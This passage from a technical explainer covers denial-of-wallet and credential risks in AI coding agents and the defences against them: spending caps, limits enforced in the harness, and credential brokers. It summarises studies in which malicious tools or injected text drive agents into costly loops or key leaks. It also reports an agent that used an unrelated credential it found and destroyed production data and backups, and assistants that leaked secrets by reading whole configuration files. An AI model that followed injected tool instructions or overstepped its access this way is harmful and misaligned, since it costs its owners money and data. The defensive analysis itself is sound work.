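Most of these models are old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones could do better or worse. A better model might notice that page after page adds nothing. But developers choose newer models because they keep working on a hard task for hours, which gives an attack more calls to exploit. The tests don't show which effect is larger.

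Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker can already rewrite what an approved remote tool returns, and they do not estimate how often that happens. A stranger who sends a fake error report to Sentry controls only part of one return. If that part is 20,000 tokens long and reaches the agent after its first call, it adds 380,000 tokens over a 20-call session. At Fable 5.2's prices, those tokens cost $3.04 without caching or $0.27 with it. To raise the bill further, the stranger has to get the agent to keep making calls.

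### Why the published ratios cannot be ranked

Three other studies report ratios of 658, 142 and 16, but each compares different quantities:

| Study | What the ratio compares | Highest ratio | Amounts behind it | Where the agent ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | All input in a session with the input of its first call | 14,293 | Not given for that session | A test harness connected to real model services |
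| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens with a malicious tool server and with the normal one | 658 | 57,255 tokens against 87 | A simulator |
| Lee and colleagues | All tokens with malicious tools installed and without them | 142 | 6.5 million tokens against 45,900 | Qwen-Code, a coding agent |
| Dong and Lu | Input tokens with a malicious skill and in a normal request | 16 | 218,697 tokens against 13,337 | A full installation of OpenClaw |

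Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, altered tool servers so that each one returned its answer only after the agent had made a series of calls containing long, pointless text. A program revised the servers' wording to make the attack more effective. The agent usually still got the right answer. On one test collection, Llama-3.3-70B completed the task 96.2% of the time under attack, compared with 98.1% normally. The smallest increase in output among the six models was about 65-fold.

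The figure of 658 depends on a very short normal answer of 87 tokens. At Fable 5.2's price, that answer would cost about a third of a cent, and the 57,255 output tokens produced under attack would cost $2.29. In the same study, Llama-3.3-70B produced 81,830 tokens under attack, which would cost more at the same price, but its ratio was only 315 because its normal answer was longer.

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, added 14 malicious tools to the 44 that a developer might have in Qwen-Code. Through these tools, the agent received requests to repeat checks, return to an earlier stage of its work, or take on side tasks. Each request looked reasonable, but together they formed a loop. The researchers used seven programming problems that all the models could normally solve, and they had to stop some runs after the agents exhausted their budgets without producing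 an answer.

In their results, the highest ratio may not be the worst outcome. MiniMax-M2 had the ratio of 142 and used an average of 6.5 million tokens under attack. GLM-4.6 had a ratio of 101 but used 33.8 million tokens, about five times as many, because it also used more tokens in normal work. As input to Fable 5.2, those 33.8 million tokens would cost about $270 without caching, or $7 if nearly all of them came from the cache. An estimate of the bill based only on the token count could therefore be off by a factor of almost forty.

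Dong and Lu (2026), in *Clawdrain*, tried an attack similar to that of Zhou and colleagues in a more realistic setting. They packaged it as a skill for OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed, and ran it with three commercial models. An early version of the paper reported an increase of six to seven times, according to Zhang and colleagues. The revised version reports input increases of 2.7 to 16.4 times.

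The attack was supposed to make the model write out long sequences, but in the real installation, agents with shell access wrote short scripts to produce them. This weakened the attack in a way that a simulator would have missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro never generated more than 1,273 output tokens, and almost all of the increase in its cost came from resending a growing context. Normal requests were also much larger than in the simulator, between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens, which kept the ratios down.

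In the worst case, the cost per request rose from about $0.02 to $0.29 for Gemini and from $0.19 to $1.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the agent also failed to return the expected answer. Dong and Lu describe these costs as upper bounds because they did not apply the caching discount, and more than 90% of the input in both cases came from the cache. However, they had switched off scheduled runs to protect their own accounts. At their prices, an attack that added $0.82 to a job running every hour would cost about $20 more a day.

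*Autonomy Comes with Costs*, by Luo, Dai and colleagues, counts flaws instead of measuring a ratio. Their system, AgentDoS, uses fuzzing, which feeds a program many varied inputs and watches for failures. Zhang and colleagues report that it found 36 resource-exhaustion flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents. This suggests that missing limits are common in such agents, but it doesn't show how much an attacker could add to the bill. Some of the flaws may use up an agent's own computing resources without adding much to token charges.

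### An estimate for the booking site

Suppose each call in the gym's labelling job uses 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, and the job has no tools, so the agent makes one call per issue. A thousand fake issues would cost $4.50 on Claude Haiku 4.5, at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. They would cost $36 on Fable 5.2, and the developers would probably mind cleaning up the issues more than paying either bill.

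The bill could be much higher if the job can search the project and read web pages. If every fake issue made Fable 5.2 run 20 tool calls that each returned 20,000 tokens, the input for a thousand issues would cost about $4,600 with caching and $32,000 without it. Not every issue would do this, and GitHub might block the account first. Still, removing the tools lowers the worst plausible bill by a factor of more than 100 and prevents the leaks discussed earlier.

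Sessions that developers start themselves need a separate estimate, because a stranger cannot choose how many there are. The developers can read P and the usual number of calls from the harness's usage records. For T, they should use the largest result each tool can return, since an attacker will not stick to the average. Anthropic's enterprise customers spend an average of $13 per developer per day, so a single session that wastes $5 is noticeable but not disastrous. A popular skill could cause the same waste in every session at a company with 500 developers, which would be expensive.

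### When somebody else uses the key

An attacker who obtains the gym's model API key can send requests without using the gym's agent, at any hour and to any model the key permits, and the provider charges the gym. The attacker chooses the size and number of requests, so only the provider's rate limits and the account's spending limit restrict the bill. An injected instruction can also lead to this kind of theft, as in Guan's attacks on Claude Code Security Review and the Gemini CLI Action, which both exposed the project's model key.

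People who steal API keys have a clearer motive than attackers who use injection to waste tokens, because they can use or sell the access. In February 2025, the security company Sysdig described a proxy server that passed its users' requests to model providers under stolen keys. In four and a half days, the server had handled more than two billion tokens, worth almost $50,000. That sum was spread over an unknown number of victims.

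In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group it calls Storm-2139 of collecting customers' exposed credentials and reselling access to Microsoft's AI services, which buyers then used to make images the company prohibits. The case documents the resale trade but gives no public figure for the customers' losses.

A developer at a small company reported a much larger individual loss in February 2026. The developer said somebody used a stolen Google Gemini key to run up about $82,000 in charges in two days, while the company normally spent about $180 a month. The company may not have had to pay all of the charges. The reported charges were about 24,000 times the cost of the most expensive session that Zhang and colleagues priced.

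Some attacks fall between the two routes. Zhang and colleagues cite LeechHijack, a study in which a malicious tool gives the victim's agent extra work to do for the attacker. The attacker gets useful computing without stealing the key, but only while the victim's agent is running.

### Evidence outside the laboratory

The public evidence for injection attacks that raise running costs is almost entirely experimental. In 2021, Kelly and colleagues knew of no recorded denial-of-wallet attack on serverless systems. Zhang and colleagues do not estimate how common such attacks on agents are or what would motivate them. Zhou and colleagues used a simulator, and Dong and Lu attacked only their own installations and accounts. None of the studies identifies a real victim whose bill rose because of an injected instruction.

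Agents waste resources even without an attacker. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents with access to email, Discord and a file system. They fell into long conversational loops, and after harmless requests they started background processes with no stopping condition. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents exceeded their budgets.

The absence of known victims is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. In several of the experiments the agent still gave the right answer, and a few extra dollars on a bill can look like the result of a difficult bug. Few owners would search a session's record for a planted instruction over that amount. But an attacker gains little from wasting someone else's tokens, while a stolen key can be resold. An owner who finds a large unexplained charge should therefore check first for a stolen key or an accidental loop.

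## Setting limits on tokens, tool calls and spending

An owner can cap the cost of a session without knowing whether an attacker, a fault or a hard bug is raising it. Enforcing the cap requires a running total of the cost and a way to block the next model call. In a coding agent, the harness is the best place for both.

### Why the limit belongs in the harness

Zhang and colleagues put their controls just before the harness sends a tool return to the model, because the account holder pays for that return again on every later call. At that point the harness can calculate how large the next call will be, how many calls the session has made and how much money is left, and it can still block the call.

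The other parts of the system have less information. A tool server doesn't have access to the budget, and in an attack its responses may be the source of the problem. The provider knows the full cost of a call only after it ends. Providers let customers cap monthly spending, but Microsoft points out that such a cap can't stop a single runaway session, and that the monthly bill doesn't show which session was responsible.

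Models predict their own token use poorly. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models inspect the code for 500 real bug reports and then estimate how many tokens each repair would take. The correlation between estimated and actual use was never above 0.39, and all eight models tended to guess too low. Token use also varied by up to 30 times between runs on the same bug. Newer models may estimate better, but an attacker's text could still influence the estimate because the model reads that text.

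Many existing safeguards react too late. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogued the 63 budget overruns mentioned earlier, none of which needed an attacker. Retry loops, in which an agent repeats a failing step, formed the largest group in the wider catalogue, and one user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending. Khan searched for projects with such problems, so the catalogue doesn't show how common overruns are. The cases still show why an alert is not enough, since a loop can keep spending until somebody reads the message.

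### Four limits and their thresholds

Zhang and colleagues combined four limits and tested them at three settings:

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per session / per call | 20,000 / 8,000 | 50,000 / 20,000 | 200,000 / 100,000 | Very long contexts | Expensive output |
| Growth in input since the previous call | 5,000 tokens, or 2 times the first call | 10,000 tokens, or 3 times | 50,000 tokens, or 10 times | A sudden large return | Steady growth just under the threshold |
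| Tool calls: turns in a row / per turn / total | 3 / 2 / 10 | 5 / 3 / 15 | 10 / 5 / 30 | Loops, even with tiny returns | A few very expensive calls |
| Cumulative cost | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 | Any mix of charges, including output | The call that crosses the limit |

The comparison with the first call applies only when the input has grown by more than 2,000 tokens. Without this minimum, a session that began with a one-line question would trigger the limit almost immediately.

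These thresholds are far too low for most coding agents. The session in the earlier cost estimate starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per call. If the session limit counts cumulative input, that session would exceed the moderate limit on its fourth call and the relaxed limit on its eleventh. On Fable 5.2, it would cost more than $0.10 by the second call. An owner can use the same four kinds of limit but has to set them higher.

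Spending can exceed the limit by the cost of one call because the harness adds each charge only after the provider reports it. If a session has spent $0.09 of a $0.10 budget, the next call goes ahead whatever its price. The excess was half a cent in the researchers' worst test at the moderate setting. In a coding agent it could be several dollars, since a 500,000-token context that has dropped out of Fable 5.2's cache costs $5 to store again.

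The harness can prevent the overshoot by reserving the most that the next call could cost, refusing the call if that amount exceeds the remaining budget, and releasing whatever the call doesn't use. Khan tested this in 160 live sessions without an overrun. The default estimate reserved four to six times the actual cost, so a session could stop with much of its budget unspent. A more exact token count brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds per call. A cap on the visible answer may not cover hidden reasoning, so a call could still cost more than the amount reserved. For reasoning models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own reasoning limits.

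Agents that share a budget can overspend even if each one checks it. If two agents both see $1 remaining and each starts an 80-cent call, both checks pass and together they spend $1.60. In Khan's test, an unprotected counter overspent in all 30 trials, while a counter that let only one agent at a time check and update the balance never did. Code with this mistake won't compile when it uses Khan's own library, but for a single agent a four-line counter worked just as well.

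### What the tests showed

Zhang and colleagues first applied the limits to recordings of 41 attacks and noted where each session would have ended. All three settings stopped all 41. The growth limit acted first in 40 of them, usually on the second or third call. Without it, five of the six kinds of attack cost 4 to 15 times as much and ran until another limit stopped them on the fourth to sixth call.

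Recorded attacks don't adapt to the limits, but an attacker who knows that the growth limit is 10,000 tokens can add 9,999 each time. The researchers wrote seven sequences to test the limits' weak points, including one like this, and the four limits together stopped them all at a cost of no more than $0.105 each. However, they checked these sequences offline, against thresholds they had set themselves. In live sessions, where the attacks also didn't adapt, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attacks, and a provider's own cap on request size stopped the other two.

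The cost limit depends least on this evidence because it doesn't have to recognise an attack. If the harness counts every charge correctly, even a perfectly adapted attacker can spend no more than the session's budget plus the cost of one call. The attacker can still waste money over many sessions, so the owner also needs a limit on total spending across sessions.

The moderate growth limit interrupted 2 of 1,050 benign runs, both of which had unusually small first calls. The runs lasted at most eight turns and used simulated tool returns, so a coding agent would probably trigger more false alarms. Opening one 25,000-token page of documentation would be enough to trigger the moderate limit. A flat ceiling of 20,000 tokens caught the same six kinds of attack with no false alarms, but only after 26% of the attack's cost had been incurred, compared with 5% for a slightly adjusted growth limit.

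The fixed limit on consecutive tool calls was unusable for longer work. At the moderate setting, it interrupted all 60 runs of legitimate workflows with 8 to 12 steps, each time at the sixth turn. The researchers then changed the rule so that a long chain of calls counted against the session only if its input was also growing abnormally. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 runs, although the separate $0.10 cost limit still stopped seven. The full set of limits still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. However, the researchers had used the same 60 runs to design the new rule, so those runs are not an independent test of it.

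### Keeping, deleting or compressing old tool returns

The harness can also reduce the cost of later calls by sending less of the history. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping old tool returns whole, replacing them with a short note of their origin, and compressing them to the facts the task needed. Ordinary code did the compression, so it required no extra model call. They tested these methods on 12 small tasks in two versions, using models served by Groq and Mistral.

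In one version, each return repeated the facts so far and added useless material. On Mistral, the mean cost of keeping the full history was 35.9% higher than with deletion and 30.0% higher than with compression. On Groq, it was 22.3% and 21.2% higher. These figures include caching discounts. Deletion and compression might save less on Fable 5.2 because its caching discount is so large.

In the other version, each return contained a fact that the agent would need later. With deletion, the agent completed 2 of 12 tasks on each service. With compression, it completed 10 of 12 on one service and 11 of 12 on the other, about as many as with the full history. Deleting old returns is therefore cheap, but the agent fails most tasks that depend on them.

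The tasks were sums, sorts and similar operations over three tool calls, in a format the researchers designed. It is harder to write code that picks out the line of a test log that will matter ten steps later. Claude Code instead has a model summarise the history when the context gets near its limit. Anthropic warns that this is a large request, because the model has to read everything it summarises. A model-written summary might also carry over an injected instruction.

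Filtering a tool's output before it enters the context avoids some of these problems. Anthropic gives the example of a hook, a script that the harness runs automatically, that passes on only the error lines of a 10,000-line log, reducing tens of thousands of tokens to hundreds. This filter won't remove an instruction that an attacker has put in an error line.

### Budgets that grow with progress

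A fixed budget stops a session at the same amount whether it is nearly finished or making no progress. Zhang and colleagues tried releasing more money as the agent reached milestones. The harness checked each milestone itself because a model or a tool could report false progress. The researchers ran 24 workflows under both policies. With a fixed $0.10, the agent completed 13. With $0.10 at the start, $0.13 after seven of ten milestones and $0.16 after all ten, it completed 22.

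The comparison doesn't show that checking progress helped, because the progress-based sessions could also spend up to 60% more. The fixed budget interrupted nine sessions, each after nine of the ten milestones, so a slightly larger fixed budget might have let them finish too. Caching also complicated the comparison, because eight of the nine interruptions came when the fixed-budget session ran first, before the other session had left any text in the provider's cache. A fair test would give both policies the same spending limit and equal benefit from caching.

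Progress checks still make sense for work with a clear measure of success. A coding harness could raise the agent's spending limit when more tests pass, provided the agent can't edit those tests.

### Who enforces limits today

Tool servers rarely provide these safeguards. Zhang and colleagues audited the full code of 95 randomly chosen public repositories for MCP servers and the software that connects them. They found that 17 (17.9%) had at least one of the four kinds of safeguard in working form. Only one repository limited cost, and none had all four kinds.

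The researchers also reported the problem to the maintainers of the MCP Python SDK, a kit for building MCP software. The maintainers closed the report and replied that the host application is responsible for limiting what goes back into the context. That is reasonable, because a tool server has no access to the session's budget. A server can still cap the size of its own answers, but the harness has to decide how often to pay for them. The audit doesn't show how many harnesses set such a limit, and it would miss limits that exist only in a deployment's settings.

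Agent products and model providers offer several kinds of stop:

| Set-up | Available stop | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude team or enterprise plan | A usage allowance, then an optional spending limit | A person, a group or the organisation |
| Claude Code through Anthropic's developer platform | An optional workspace spending limit | All Claude Code use in the workspace |
| Claude Code through a cloud provider | The cloud provider's billing controls, or a self-hosted gateway | The cloud account, or each user |
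| Claude Code started from a script | Optional limits on dollars and turns | One session |
| Codex | A token budget, since version 0.142.0 | One session |
| Mistral | An optional monthly limit | API and Vibe use in one workspace |

The workspace limit is optional, and an administrator has to set it. Anthropic describes Claude Code on an API key as having "no hard stop", meaning that by default the account pays for whatever it uses. For enterprise users, hard caps take effect immediately, and Anthropic's *A guide to cost visibility and control in Claude* recommends looking at a month of real usage before setting them. Waiting a month is sensible for people, but an unattended job should have a low cap from its first day because a stranger may be able to start it.

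Claude Code's per-session dollar limit works only when a script runs the agent without an interactive screen. Even then, spending can exceed the limit. With a one-cent limit, a request for a 2,000-word essay cost about eight cents before it ended.

Monthly limits are coarser. The one described in Mistral AI's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* covers a whole workspace, so a single bad session could use up everyone's budget. Only a provider's limit restricts a thief with a stolen key, so the key's owner needs one as well as a limit in the harness. A company that builds its own agents can follow AWS, Amazon's cloud service, which recommends ending a session when it reaches a limit on iterations or cost, capping its tool calls, and slowing down requests as a daily budget runs out.

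OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, calls this problem "unbounded consumption". Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommends limits on input size, request rates, running time and queued actions, along with monitoring for unusual use. It mostly describes somebody sending an application too many requests or very demanding ones. A cap on request rates is less effective against an injected instruction, which can make an agent's own calls steadily more expensive without making them more frequent.

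The edition of the LLM Top 10 that OWASP (2026) released on 3 August puts more emphasis on agents. According to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), it moved unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth place and added advice on token counting, hard spending caps, and circuit breakers that limit loops and recursion depth. Incident data made up only a quarter of the ranking's weight and a community vote made up most of the rest, so the higher rank is only weak evidence that these incidents have become more common.

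### Setting a budget from usage records

Past sessions are a better basis for a budget than an estimate of a task's difficulty. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7% of the bugs that experts expected to take under 15 minutes took more tokens to fix than the average bug rated at over an hour. A trial run may help with unfamiliar work. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap probe can predict the cost of a new coding task.

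Suppose the two developers of the gym's booking site used Fable 5.2 for 200 bug-fixing sessions last month and spent $220 in total. Half of the sessions cost less than $0.80, 190 cost less than $3, and the most expensive cost $7. They set a warning at $3 per session, which would have appeared about ten times that month.

They also decide that no session should cost more than $10. To allow for the overshoot, they estimate the most expensive single call they expect. Storing a 200,000-token context that has dropped out of the cache costs $2, and 10,000 output tokens cost $0.40, for a total of $2.40. The harness should therefore stop making calls once a session's total reaches $7.60. That limit would not have interrupted any of last month's sessions.

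Stopping the most expensive sessions may also lose less useful work than expected. When Bai and colleagues ranked four runs on the same bug by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. Some long tasks do need a larger budget, so the harness should save the work when it stops a session and let a developer raise the limit.

If all 200 sessions reached $10, the month would cost $2,000. The developers therefore set a workspace limit of $500, a little more than twice the normal total. They would have no agent if they reached that limit, so they also set an alert at $30 a day, nearly three times their normal spending on a working day.

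The issue-labelling job gets its own workspace, key and monthly limit of $5. At the earlier estimate for Haiku 4.5, that pays for about 1,100 issues. A stranger who floods the project with issues can spend the $5 and leave later issues without labels, but can't use up the developers' budget.

### Telling an attack from a loop or a long task

When a session reaches its limit, the developers need to know why before they extend it. The cause often leaves traces in the log:

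| What to check | Attack through a tool | Faulty loop | Honest long task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in input | Jumps or climbs after returns from one outside source | Small, regular increases | Jumps when the agent opens new files or runs tests |
| What leads to the next call | Text in a return that suggests another page or check | The same error again | A new question about the code |
| Repetition | New requests that bring little new information | The same call with the same result | Repeated reading and testing between edits |
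| Progress | The task may still succeed, with many unnecessary steps | None | More tests pass, or the agent rules out possible causes |

No single row is conclusive, because a genuine attempt at an impossible task can look much like a faulty loop. Bai and colleagues found that expensive runs viewed and edited the same files more often. In several of the costlier models, about half of all file actions were repeats, even on bugs that every model fixed. Models also tended to spend more on the 100 bugs that none of them could fix, apparently because they didn't detect when to stop.

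The source of the growth is more informative. On subscription plans, Claude Code shows what share of recent usage came from each skill, plugin and MCP server. Anthropic says a server's share counts only the requests that consumed one of its results. The figure may therefore leave out the usage from carrying a large result through later calls, so the developers should also check the size of each result in the session record.

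Developers who suspect that a tool's output is driving up the cost of a task can run the task again from the same starting point with the tool disconnected, or with a short handwritten summary in place of its output. A single cheaper run is weak evidence, because in Bai and colleagues' tests the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. If several runs cost far less without the tool, its output probably caused the increase. The developers should then read that output to see whether it contains a planted instruction or is just badly designed.

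When someone uses a stolen key, the provider charges for calls that don't appear in the harness's records. Small differences between the provider's figures and the harness's are normal, because Claude Code calculates its dollar figures from list prices and its local history covers only one machine. But if the provider's records include thousands of calls made when no harness was running, the developers should revoke the key before investigating further.

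## Storing credentials where the agent cannot read them

A spending limit caps the loss from a stolen model key, but the loss from a stolen database password or cloud key usually has no cap. The developers of the gym's booking site can keep these credentials where the agent cannot read them. An injected instruction then cannot make the agent leak them, and the agent cannot expose them by accident when it reads or prints too much.

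### From a pasted key to a stolen one

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) divides a credential leak into five stages: introduction, copying, trigger, use, and reuse elsewhere. Suppose one of the gym's developers wants her agent to fix the emails the site sends to members.

She gives the agent the email service's key by pasting it into the chat. She could also have put it in a rule file, in the configuration of an MCP server, or in a `.env` file, the plain text file where many projects keep their settings and keys. The harness immediately sends the key to the model provider, sends it again with every later call, and saves it in the session's history. The key may also end up in logs, error messages and the code the agent writes.

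An injected instruction or an ordinary mistake can make the agent disclose or misuse the key. Somebody can then use the key for anything it permits, which here includes writing to every member of the gym. Most API keys work for whoever presents them, so the key can also be reused elsewhere.

Kenney and colleagues point out that the first two stages disappear if no reusable credential enters the agent's context or environment. The use stage remains, because a misled agent can still send a harmful request through a channel that adds the credential for it.

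Developers often put credentials in an agent's rule or configuration files. Radware's *The New .env* reports that two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential through an agent's rule file had it in none of their other documentation. Kenney and colleagues cite a count by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, of 23.8 million secrets in public GitHub commits in 2024, 25% more than the year before. Many of those secrets may have stopped working or never been valid. More recently, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. The number confirmed to work is a better measure of the danger than the total. GitGuardian partly blames quick-start guides that tell developers to paste credentials into these files.

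The vendor also examined 6,943 machines infected by a worm called Shai-Hulud 2 and found 33,185 different secrets, almost five per machine. The worm did not have to mislead an agent to get them, so removing credentials from a laptop also protects against ordinary malware.

### Leaks without an attacker

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a coding assistant that leaked credentials during a routine code review. It couldn't find its configuration file, so it collected all the environment variables on the computer. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read whole configuration files and leaked production passwords and credentials for a human-resources system. The account comes from a vendor, apparently NordLayer, which has a reason to publicise such cases. The behaviour is plausible, though, because reading a whole file is the simplest way to find one setting. A script that lists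 the names of the settings without their values would often have been enough.

The NHI Management Group, an industry group concerned with the credentials that software uses, describes a more destructive case. A coding agent ran into a credential error, searched its workspace for another credential, and found a long-lived one in a file unrelated to its task. It used that credential and destroyed the production data and its backups. The same persistence leads agents to run the fixes suggested in error messages. Without the second credential, the agent would probably have had to report the error.

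Permission prompts can lead to leaked credentials. When Claude Code asks to run a command, the developer can approve it and choose not to be asked again. Claude Code then saves the command, including any password or key it contains, in a settings file. Some developers have published that file with their code. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security vendor Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed in 1,994 public repositories.

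InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that 1,122 of 2,539 secrets were in the settings file and 1,160 were in Git history, shared settings and saved chat transcripts, which leaves 257 unaccounted for. A team therefore has to search more than the current version of the settings file.

### Skills that print their keys

In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often downloadable skills leak credentials. In February 2026 they recorded all 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP and drew a random sample of 17,022. Keyword searches and code analysis narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in Claude Code with fake keys, three times on ordinary work and three times with a hostile instruction in the material it read. Three reviewers then examined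 the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously.

Of the skills sampled, 520 (3.1%) had confirmed leaks, with 1,708 separate issues among them. Of these, 83 were malicious. The other 437 contained 1,371 flaws that their developers had apparently introduced by accident.

Debug logging caused 1,007 of those 1,371 flaws, or 73.5%. Programmers often make a program print a value to check that it is correct, then forget to remove the line. The value would normally appear briefly on the developer's own screen, but an agent's harness adds the program's output to the model's context. A printed key therefore goes to the model provider, and the model can repeat it to anyone who prompts it successfully. One skill for Google's office applications printed its sign-in credentials this way.

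Chen and colleagues describe 466 of the 520 skills as leaking during normal use. Their own classification suggests a lower number, because 237 of the skills leaked in at most one of three ordinary runs and leaked mainly when exposed to hostile text. However, the code analysis could not follow a credential from one variable to another, so it must have missed some leaks. The results also come from a single marketplace.

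In 107 skills, the developer had written a credential directly into the source code. About 72% of these skills had signs of AI assistance in their commit messages, and the researchers suspect that AI coding tools make the practice more common. That is plausible, but the figure is weak evidence without the rate of AI assistance among skills that had no hardcoded credentials.

After the researchers reported the problem, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with credentials in the source code, but the same credentials survived in more than 50 forks. Deleting a credential from the original project leaves it in that project's Git history and in every fork whose owner hasn't removed it. Revoking the credential at the service that issued it is the only fix that works for every copy, including unknown ones.

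Chen and colleagues recommend that harnesses remove anything that looks like a credential from program output before adding it to the context. This would catch many accidental leaks but would not reliably stop an attacker, since slightly changing a key's form has already defeated GitHub's scanner.

### Comparing the places to keep a credential

An operating-system keychain encrypts stored credentials and unlocks them when the user logs in. A secrets manager stores credentials centrally, records who fetches them, and can often replace them on a schedule. With workload identity, which Cline now uses for publishing, a job exchanges a short-lived proof of identity for a temporary credential.

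| Where the credential is | Can the agent read it? | Can the agent use it? | Could a thief reuse it? | What it costs to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain file, such as `.env` | Yes, if the agent can open the file | Yes | Yes, until someone revokes it | Nothing |
| Environment variable | Yes, and so can every command the agent starts | Yes | Yes, until someone revokes it | Almost nothing |
| Operating-system keychain | Often, once the developer has unlocked it and approved the program that reads it | Yes | Yes, once a program has read it | Little on a laptop, but awkward for unattended jobs |
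| Secrets manager that gives the value to the agent's process | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the next replacement | A service to run or rent, and rules about who may fetch what |
| Credential broker outside the agent's reach | No | Yes, for approved requests | Not from the agent's environment, though the broker is itself a target | A proxy, its certificates, and a rule for each service |
| Short-lived workload identity | Usually, unless a broker holds it | Yes | Only until it expires, often within minutes or hours | Setting up trust with each service, where the service supports it |

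Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* explains that an agent session inherits the model, GitHub and cloud keys that a developer has set as environment variables in her terminal's start-up file. Every command the agent runs receives these keys too, even if the agent never looks for them. Magpie's first protection is to start the agent without these variables, but the agent can still open a project file that contains a secret.

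A secrets manager protects a credential in storage. If a developer starts her agent with a command that fetches the database password into an environment variable, the password is encrypted on the server but readable in the agent's process. An injected instruction can make the agent read it there, just as it could from a `.env` file. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that a stored secret placed in the environment is still exposed to code the agent generates. The manager still keeps the password out of the repository and makes it easier to replace. Its log won't reveal the theft, because the agent's process fetches the password every day.

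Short-lived credentials mainly limit reuse elsewhere, because an attacker may still obtain one through an injected instruction, as in RyotaK's attack. Combining the two approaches gives stronger protection. Lens' *Credential Bindings* describes a proxy that obtains credentials for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Each credential lasts 60 seconds, and the proxy renews it without giving the agent a long-lived credential.

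Any central store also concentrates risk. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, which announced in June 2024 that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored for hosted applications. It advised affected users to replace their credentials. For a small team, a well-run broker is still likely to be safer than copies of credentials on every laptop, but it needs prompt updates and very few administrators.

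### A brokered request, step by step

Suppose the booking site's agent needs to list the project's open issues on GitHub. With a broker, the request goes like this:

1. A developer gives the broker the real GitHub credential and a rule that allows its use only for GitHub's API address.
2. The harness starts the agent in a sandbox whose only route to the network is through the broker. Wherever a program expects the credential, the sandbox contains a placeholder.
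3. The model issues a tool call, and the resulting command sends a request with the placeholder in it.
4. The broker compares the destination with its rule. It refuses a request to any other address, or forwards it without a credential.
5. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real credential and sends the request to GitHub over its own encrypted connection.
6. GitHub replies to the broker, which records the request and passes the reply to the agent.

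The agent gets its list of issues. If an injected instruction then makes it send out every variable and file it can reach, the attacker receives only the placeholder.

Steps 4 and 5 are difficult because a program normally encrypts its traffic all the way to GitHub, so a proxy in the middle cannot change it. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes two solutions. The broker can decrypt each request and encrypt it again, if the sandbox trusts a certificate that the broker issued. This works for any web service, but some programs ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly. Or the developers can give the agent a tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the GitHub request itself. Nothing has to be decrypted, but somebody must write or install a tool for each service.

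Some programs reject a placeholder because it doesn't have the format of a real key. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a separate kind of secret for these programs and for services that expect the key in the body of a request. Docker also lets the developer sign in to some agents outside the sandbox, so the resulting credential never enters it.

A broker can run on a laptop too. The software company Infisical documents one that loads the real credentials into its own memory without writing them to disk. It checks that the sandbox can confine the agent, starts the agent inside it, and revokes any temporary credentials when the session ends. The check is essential because an unconfined agent may be able to access a broker running under the same account, as Copilot could access other processes in Guan's attack.

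### Corvic's test of its own broker

In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested their company's own broker, Corvic Security Vault. They ran code inside its sandbox with access to one connector at a time. A connector is a stored credential together with the address it is for. The researchers chose 16 security probes and wrote down the expected result of each in advance.

A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code that sent it held no credential. Searches of the environment variables and 12 common file locations found no credential. The researchers also sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, and no credential appeared in the replies. OpenAI's API, which had no connector, rejected a request because it carried no key. Without the successful GitHub request, these results could have come from a sandbox that was offline.

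All 16 probes gave the expected result, but one of the two connectors didn't work. It was for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. FRED requires the key in the web address, but the connector put it in a header, so FRED rejected the request, though nothing leaked. The researchers scored security and function separately, so the broken connector didn't lower the perfect security score.

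Sixteen hand-picked probes of one product can't provide a failure rate, and Corvic had an interest in the outcome. Harder cases remain untested, such as an approved service that redirects a request to another address or one that an attacker has taken over. A team that buys a broker should test redirects before relying on it. Kenney and colleagues also acknowledge that the vault does little about overly broad credentials, whose permissions need separate limits.

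### What Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub provide

Anthropic's cloud sessions use a broker for GitHub and keep the real credential on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, Git inside the virtual machine uses a limited credential, which a proxy checks and swaps for the real one. The proxy allows pushes only to the session's current branch and GitHub API requests only to repositories attached to the session.

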